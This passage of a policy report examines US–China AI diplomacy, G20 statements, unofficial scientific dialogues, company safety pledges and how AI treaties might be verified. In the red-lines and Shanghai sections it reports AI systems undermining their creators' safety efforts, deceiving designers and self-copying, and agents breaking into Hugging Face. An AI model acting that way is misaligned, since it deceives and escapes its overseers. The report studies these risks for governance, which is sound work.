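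They also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), under which governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can and write new ones only to fill gaps. When governments weigh a rule, they should consider what is lost by adopting a technology late. International cooperation is to be voluntary.

This approach works better for systemic risks within a single sector than for those posed by general-purpose AI models, which belong to no one sector. A bank supervisor already knows how a failed payment system can hurt other banks, and can require tests for such a failure whether the cause is an AI attack or a power cut. But a medical regulator may examine how hospitals use a general-purpose model, and a transport regulator may examine how railways use it, without either checking whether it can help someone design a pathogen. The principles would allow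 a new rule to fill this gap, although the ministers did not acknowledge it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed to the innovation statement, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The count may be inexact, since Trump had said that South Africa would not be invited to the American G20 meetings, and the ministers wrote only on behalf of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". China probably did agree. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that members agreed on the innovation statement but split with China over a separate finance ministers' text that week. The finance text has a footnote recording China's objections, while the innovation statement has none.

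The finance ministers came closer to naming a systemic risk. Meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, the G20 (2026) ministers and central bankers welcomed investment in AI and recognized "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". They said they looked forward to guidance on responsible use of AI from the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the main economies. Stan reports that the board's chair had just told the ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. China objected to four paragraphs of the ministers' statement, on the world economy, trade imbalances and debt, but to none of those on AI.

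The United States and China have a common position on AI and finance, and both already belong to a working body on the subject. Finance may be the most practical place to start, because central bankers in both countries would suffer from the same failure and have spent years discussing other failures with each other.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, at a golf resort owned by Trump's family. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Expectations for the formal agenda should be low, because sources told the South China Morning Post in the summer that Washington had cut it back and saw the summit largely as a backdrop for Trump's meeting with Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

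### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and wants to use it for a more ambitious agreement. Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Before the summit, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

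Washington and Beijing have already accepted something close to the first two ideas. Xi has asked for human control of AI, and Bessent has reported an understanding on human involvement in major military action. Both governments have promised to warn each other about serious incidents.

Independent checking is much harder. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside AI companies. Some American companies have accepted British testers, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting the other's experts into its AI companies. A compact could instead require each country to appoint its own independent experts and publish a summary of their findings. Each country would trust the other's summary less than its own experts' findings, but would still learn more than it does now.

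The fourth guardrail involves a dispute about open models. Burnham wants developers to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", which conflicts with the open release of most Chinese models and with the Trump administration's support for open models. Both governments could agree that terrorists should not have dangerous models and still reject limits on open release.

Burnham has time to negotiate, since leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). He has also borrowed Trump's word "guardrails", which may help. But the G20 works by consensus, Trump will still be president, and his officials have just spent a year persuading members not to build new institutions. Britain could get all 20 to sign by weakening the section on checking, or keep that section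 and accept fewer signatories. A strong compact on advanced AI would be worth much less than its list of members suggested if either the United States or China stayed out.

### Whether the forums produce more than words

These forums are easy to criticize because none has stopped the release of a model or inspected a laboratory. Since Bletchley, governments have held three more AI summits and issued many statements, while companies have kept releasing stronger models on their own schedules. Officials may even do harm if they let the public think that a declaration has dealt with a danger.

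But some forums have produced institutions that outlast the politicians who founded them. Bengio's report has continued under a British government of a different party and without full American support. The UN panel delivered its first report five months after the United States voted against its members. In both cases the founders gave scientists a specific job with a deadline. The Paris and New Delhi summits relied more on voluntary projects, and it is harder to identify anything they produced that government policy now depends on.

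Finance offers the best evidence that an international body can become influential without a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 without mainland China. In 2009, after the banking crisis, the G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board and included China as a member. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 also created and China joined in 2007, cannot pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are wary of those countries, so governments change their laws to get off the lists.

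These precedents help explain the American position. Weak international bodies sometimes grow stronger, so a White House that dislikes global rules has good reason to oppose a new one early. The precedents also suggest that the network of safety institutes could eventually admit China.

The comparison with financial regulation has limits. Governments strengthened the Financial Stability Board after a crisis that had already cost them a great deal. Bank supervisors could also legally demand a bank's accounts, whereas the scientists on the UN panel cannot demand an AI company's test results. Much of the evidence about the most capable models exists only inside a few American and Chinese companies.

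## Unofficial talks and company pledges

Companies and scientists know far more about advanced AI models than the officials who negotiate over them. American and Chinese engineers, professors and former diplomats have held unofficial talks for years, and companies in both countries have made public promises about safety. Diplomats call talks among officials "Track 1", talks among people outside government "Track 2", and talks that include both groups "Track 1.5".

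### What outsiders can do

People at Track 2 meetings can suggest things that officials cannot. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants look for places where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials have no time for 100-hour discussions.

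In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, and letting Track 2 groups work out which ones. If a Chinese diplomat proposed this, U.S. officials would want to know what China expected in return. Because Sun made the proposal in an essay, Americans can reject it without causing a diplomatic incident.

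Outsiders sometimes do practical work too. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while their governments were still arguing over whether anyone could verify a test ban.

But outsiders cannot promise what a government will do, and officials can ignore them. Brookings and Tsinghua had held nine rounds of talks on military AI before the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Yet Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the Geneva session "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. His colleague Kyle Chan argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they need a "green light from the top in China".

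### Two glossaries

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, after Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a conference in Beijing. By June 2026 the two teams had met 14 times. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, was leading the American team in January 2025, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

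The teams soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. Each team wrote its own glossary so that readers could see where the meanings differed. A single negotiated definition of each term would probably have been vague. The work is slow; at Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

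The American definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) are more exact than most official texts. The definition of "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that an attack is lawful. It also requires that the weapon be tested and its operators trained. An officer with 12 seconds for each target would probably not know enough to meet this definition, but would still count as "involved" under the wording that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

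Two American texts can also define catastrophic risk very differently. The glossary defines it as a risk that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States) or make half its infrastructure or livable land unusable. In California's law on advanced models, the threshold for human harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The two texts have different purposes, but an American and a Chinese official who agreed to report "catastrophic" AI incidents could easily have different events in mind. Officials could use the glossaries to spot such a misunderstanding, but not to settle it, because neither government has adopted them.

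### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and governance experts, most of them from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two scientists from Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

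1. Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. Acting to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

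The first, fourth and fifth lines are very strict because they rule out an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. An AI agent running on a downloadable model could copy that model's files with an ordinary command if its user gave it access, so a literal reading of the first line would rule out much existing software. The signatories also wanted governments to register large models, and wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak.

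In Venice that September, the scientists turned to how governments might enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three main requests. It asked national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. It called for rules requiring developers of the most capable models to show, with strong evidence, that a model is safe before releasing it. It also asked governments and charities to pay for independent research into ways of verifying safety claims, including claims by other states.

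The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. The participants wrote that some systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they again asked developers for safety evidence and called for red lines, this time ones an international body could help verify. They also wanted researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards later.

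By their London meeting in April 2026, the scientists were much less confident that harm could be prevented. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement in both languages. Its signatories expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and thought some damage was "now likely". They recommended early access for trusted defenders, testing before release, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and delays for models above agreed danger thresholds. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

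The scientists' own evidence indicates that within about two years, developers had reached or come close to at least two of the Beijing lines, those on cyberattacks and weapons. If the harm counts as serious, OpenAI's agents crossed the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face. Whether any system had crossed the fifth is less clear, because a system that sometimes deceives its makers may not do so consistently. No government had adopted the lines as law, so developers faced no consequences for crossing them.

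### Research that rivals could share

Scientists met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to list research that both sides would find useful, a less ambitious goal than agreeing on red lines. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. All of them took part as individuals, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as "not a policy document".

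The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them after release. The 2026 edition concluded that prevention alone was not working, so it added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. Its priorities include safeguards that are hard to remove from open models, and tests that still work when a model recognizes it is being tested. It also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which suggests that more research will not help much unless companies have a reason to use it.

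The Singapore contributors argue that rivals can share some of this research at little competitive cost. The most careful examination of that idea is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether working together in a given area would:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones;
- help the rival to catch up or pull ahead;
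- reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure;
- give the rival an opening for sabotage.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
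| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses the computers for its own models or plants a backdoor | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance also improve the model | More challenging |

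The techniques that make evaluations risky can be very simple. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Verification is usually safer because the parties can limit it to confirming a claim one of them has already made. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form.

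Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on argument, not on measurements of how much knowledge past projects had leaked, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. The ratings also don't show how risks vary within each area. Testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers reveals little, while designing checks built into chips could require both sides to discuss their most sensitive hardware. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes only "certain" risk evaluations among the promising areas, along with verification and risk-management standards.

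The official talks only partly fit this advice. Bessent expects the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models, which falls in one of the riskier areas. A shared definition of an AI incident would be safer to negotiate, and the incident channel still needs one.

### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only one from mainland China, although MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier.

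Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise is weaker than it appears because each company sets the level itself and can change it.

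The signatories only partly kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluator METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Companies with frameworks were not always open about each new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, which Google denied. The dispute matters less now for the largest American developers, because California law requires them to publish a framework and report on each new advanced model.

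Chinese companies made a separate pledge in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The first 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, be more open about how their models work and study the risks of advanced AI. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to set risk thresholds or to stop work on a model that exceeded one.

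DeepSeek's record since then is mixed. In September 2025 it published a paper on the weaknesses of its R1 model, which was the kind of openness it had promised, but its models did badly in the American government's safety tests later that month. The poor results do not break the pledge, because DeepSeek promised to test its models without promising any particular result. Chinese regulators already required companies to test public chatbots, so it is hard to tell what the pledge added.

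The Seoul pledge is stricter, but the Chinese one covers more of the companies whose models Americans worry about. Neither includes a penalty for breaking it. The scientists in London wanted governments and developers to write testing and release thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and the record of both pledges supports their position.

### Who influenced whom

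Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue take some credit for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Kahl said in January 2025 that the group had agreed on human control of launch decisions and was proud to see the presidents endorse it. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and said the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary".

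Forrest's claim is weak because the glossary is two separate documents, and the American one has no entry on the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Beijing was also still refusing to make the commitment in September 2024, after the first American glossary came out.

Some evidence supports Kahl's more modest suggestion. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams agreed that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much closer to the Lima wording than to the broader Western formula of 2022. The experts may have shown officials which narrower version Beijing could accept. But American diplomats had been pressing China on the subject for some time, and two groups looking for a modest compromise could have arrived at similar words separately.

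The evidence that unofficial talks shaped the 2026 agenda is weaker. The London scientists warned in April about criminals and terrorists using AI, and Bessent said much the same in May. However, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos ten days before the London meeting, and its hacking ability gave scientists and officials the same reason for alarm. Before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for better communication about AI incidents and joint discussion of testing, and both later became part of the official plans. But the United States proposed the alert system, so it is unlikely to have come from a Chinese scholar's essay.

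*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organizers of IDAIS, also reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines. FAR.AI, the research group that published it, is led by a signatory of the statement, and the officials may have been polite to distinguished visitors. China's safety framework of September 2025 does cover loss of control and weapons, but many other people had raised the same dangers by then, so the overlap doesn't show that the red lines influenced it.

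Agreement among these unofficial texts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people wrote them. Bengio signed the first four IDAIS statements for which the organizers list signatories, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-wrote the Bucknall paper. Saad Siddiqui, who also co-wrote that paper, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, and contributed to the Singapore report. Their agreement shows that a network of American, Chinese and other experts can agree on common wording, but not that most experts in either country would accept it.

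### Independence and leaks

Critics object that Chinese participants are not independent of their government, so Americans may mistake Beijing's position for private opinions. The lists of signatories offer some support for this objection. Two CAICT employees signed the Shanghai statement, and one of them, Wei Kai, also holds a leading post in the association behind the Chinese company pledge. In a 2026 essay, Xiao praises Beijing's openness to dialogue and asks Washington to change its "mindset", but doesn't ask anything comparable of Beijing.

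One reply is that a Chinese expert without official connections could do little to carry ideas to officials. AI Safety China notes that such experts do not speak for the government but help shape debate in China. The Americans have connections too, but Kahl had left the Pentagon before joining the talks, while CAICT's staff still work for a state body.

Chinese participants can evidently disagree with national practice on technical questions. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a text that called tests and delays particularly important for open models, the kind that China's leading developers mostly release. In Beijing, the two scientists also backed international audits, although their government resists outside scrutiny in other fields. Americans should expect less candour from Chinese participants about Chinese policy or the armed forces.

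The worry about leaks has a long history. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as the best-known AI example of foreign investment that strengthened China's technology industry. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI. Other countries benefited too. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks, and published the method for anyone to use.

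Much safety research is already public, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, so stopping unofficial talks would protect fewer secrets than critics might hope. The danger is greater when participants discuss unpublished methods, such as how to get the best performance from a model in a hacking test. Organizers can keep such methods off the agenda, but that would also exclude some of the most useful tests of whether a model is dangerous.

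## Why the agreements have been fragile

The scientists who met in London could recommend delaying dangerous models partly because none of them would have to order the delay. The two governments have promised much less, and they never held the second round of AI talks they agreed on in 2024. Neither has given a public account of the session due in November 2026.

Five explanations each account for part of this record. Cheating on a serious AI agreement might bring large benefits. It would also be hard to detect. Disputes over chips, trade and Taiwan can interrupt talks on AI. Vague wording hides disagreements until somebody has to act on it. And the commitments depend on particular leaders, who leave office or change their minds.

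### The gain from cheating

If the United States and China both agreed to stop training stronger models, a country that continued in secret could gain a military and economic lead that it might never win in an open race. Governments have broken agreements when they had less to gain. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention did not provide for inspections that might have exposed the programme.

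As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that keeping a promise is worth 3 to a government, cheating undetected is worth 5, and cheating and getting caught is worth 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) on average, so keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least 40%. The required chance of detection rises as undetected cheating becomes more valuable.

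| Illustration (invented values) | Keeping the promise | Undetected cheating | Detected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate temptation | 3 | 5 | 0 | At least 40% |
| Large temptation, such as secretly training a much stronger model | 3 | 10 | 0 | At least 70% |
| Small temptation, such as skipping a routine test of a hotline | 3 | 3.2 | 0 | About 6% |

Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on resembles the hotline test. A government would gain almost nothing by skipping a test, and the other side would notice the same day. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons also needed little checking, because neither president wanted a computer to decide whether to use them. In this illustration, a promise not to train a stronger model would need a 70% chance that a violation is detected, and neither country could be confident of that today. The two governments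 therefore tend to agree on steps that require little sacrifice, even when a more demanding one would make both safer.

The illustration treats a promise as a single bet, but governments that expect to deal with each other for decades also have a reputation to protect, which makes cheating less attractive. It also leaves out what the victim loses. A government might refuse to sign even if it thought its rival would probably comply, because one successful deception could be ruinous. Finally, the illustration assumes that inspections cost nothing, that they never lead to false accusations, and that somebody punishes the cheat. In practice, a president who discovered a secret project might keep quiet to save a trade deal.

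In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds some of these complications to a model of a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating still gets 1.0, because the only punishment is that the other country starts racing again. Deterring cheating then requires a 32% chance of detection. If a caught cheater got nothing, about 22% would be enough, so a weaker punishment requires better detection.

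At 32%, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. The risk of failure may be enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but few presidents would feel secure relying on it. Gan chose the values as an example and acknowledges that no evidence guides the most important ones.

The chance of detection an agreement needs depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race and 10% if both countries keep an agreement. If both figures were zero, the required chance of detection would be 70% under the same formulas, because a country would have less to gain from restraint and more to gain from winning. An American official who thinks AI is almost entirely good therefore needs much stronger verification than one who fears losing control of it.

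The best objection is that the gain from cheating may be smaller than it looks. A secret project would have few outside testers, its makers might lose control of what they built, and its lead might not last. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would help the follower only if it could do something decisive with a temporary lead. If leaders came to believe that it couldn't, they would need much less verification. Trump's remark in May that guardrails were difficult between competitors suggests he did not believe this at the time.

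### The difficulty of detecting it

Even a modest rule would take a lot of checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether advanced models can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. Inspectors would have to know which models exist, because otherwise a developer could test a harmless model and release a different one. Most verification proposals start with chips, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months.

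Under chip accounting, inspectors would register each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the essential chipmaking machines.

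Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest but might never account for about a million. That gap would be large, since Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips.

Inspectors would also visit the data centres that each country declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would keep them there continuously. If the inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues compare this with American slaughterhouses, which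 may not operate unless a government inspector is present. The United States and China struggle even to set a date for AI talks, and are far from accepting inspections of this kind.

Undeclared data centres may be the weakest point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But inspectors could not rule out that a government had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

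*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide the training of an advanced model on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. Meta's Llama 3 project had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory a more likely hiding place.

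Workload checks are meant to show what known chips are doing. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an operator could probably fake these signals. The check becomes more reliable if inspectors first get temporary access to the code, record the readings that approved work produces and compare later readings with them. They could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it produces the same result.

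Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure activity such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. They conclude that governments could eventually become confident in the results, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet.

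Counting operations on a chip also reveals little about how the finished model will behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists unsolved problems in proving to another country that an AI system has the properties its makers promised. One is that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, so even an honest government could make a false promise about its model.

Verification is becoming harder because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Some researchers therefore want to monitor research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to find secret projects. Monitoring research would be more intrusive than counting chips, and governments would probably resist it more.

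Detection can also come too late. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, while one that began after two years would need less than six. Under Gan's other assumptions, both countries would find monitoring worth its cost for only about 19 months. Halving the cost would extend this to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

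Gan cites two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. For example, a Chinese inspector who could confirm what an American data centre was training might also learn how to train the same model, or how to attack the building. Baker and colleagues hope that devices both sides have vetted could check a claim about a model without revealing the model itself, but such devices still need much more development.

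Still, verification does not have to be perfect. A large secret project would need engineers, electricity and money, and anyone involved might reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. If the required chance of detection is nearer 40% than 99%, a combination of weak methods might reach it.

The difficulty of detecting cheating explains why the two governments have not agreed to pause or limit advanced AI, but it cannot explain most of the failures so far. For example, the second round of talks never took place, which anyone could see without special monitoring. The governments' other quarrels are more useful for understanding why they struggle even to keep meeting.

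### Disputes over chips, trade and Taiwan

China has repeatedly suspended talks on one subject to protest about another, usually Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). That warning could apply to the AI talks, which Beijing regards as part of the relationship.

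The dispute closest to AI is over chips. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed loopholes and tightened limits on China's ability to make such chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and restricted the export of some models' weights. In May, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it.

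Under Trump, US export controls also became a bargaining tool. In September 2025 his administration issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to many companies owned by those already on it. After meeting Xi in Busan, Trump suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

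In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also eased restrictions on selling some chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip there and let them judge each application separately. The conditions included a 25% tariff and a limit on volume, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by Introl, a company that builds data centres.

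American officials describe the chip controls as a matter of national security, but Chinese negotiators had now seen Washington trade one restriction for minerals and attach a tariff to another. They could reasonably wonder whether an AI safety promise might also win them a concession. This is one reason the recommendation to keep AI talks separate from chips is hard to follow.

The administration then tightened the controls again. On 31 May it reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, a requirement dating from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Days later, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and told it to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

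The November 2026 rule dealt with a different gap, which let Chinese companies that could not buy certain chips rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

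According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its special export category for model weights.

China objected to the US chip export restrictions two days before the Shenzhen summit. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion" and said they went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry made a similar complaint and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. In these accounts, neither ministry said which understanding the United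 States had supposedly broken.

#### Copying models through their answers

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is over permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

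A Chinese developer might reply that American companies trained their own models on other people's books and websites without permission. That makes the American complaint less persuasive abroad, though it would not excuse fraudulent accounts.

The accusations of copying make cooperation on safety harder because safety testers, like those trying to copy a model, send it thousands of probing questions. An American company that fears copying will be reluctant to give Chinese testers much access to its closed models. Copying is also a safety problem, since a model may acquire another's abilities without its safeguards.

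However, copying might make a mutual pause less risky for the United States. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, through copying or other means. If the leader paused, the follower would soon have less to learn from it and would slow down too, so a country six months behind would need a year to catch up. Gan inferred the 81% from other assumptions rather than measuring it, so it justifies studying the question but not yet pausing.

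#### Pressure from Congress

Members of both parties in Congress want a harder line on China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill to control remote access to chips, according to Introl. MacCarthy and Schonander mention other efforts to limit which chips American companies can sell to China and who may use American technology in third countries. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, which gives its goods lower tariffs, and a House committee report called for limits on investment in Chinese aerospace.

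These efforts affect AI talks even when the bills fail. Chinese officials have to consider whether Trump could deliver anything he promised, and American officials have to consider how a concession would look. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise "all at once". According to AsiaOne, which carried the report, this leaves Beijing with leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Holding back also gives American critics new evidence that China does not keep its word.

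#### Agreement in spite of the disputes

Disputes over chips did not prevent the two governments from agreeing on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September, after a summer of complaints about export controls, they announced the dialogue and the incident channel. In November, two Chinese ministries condemned the remote-access rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Xi then greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport, a courtesy he had not shown any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Bessent still counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements.

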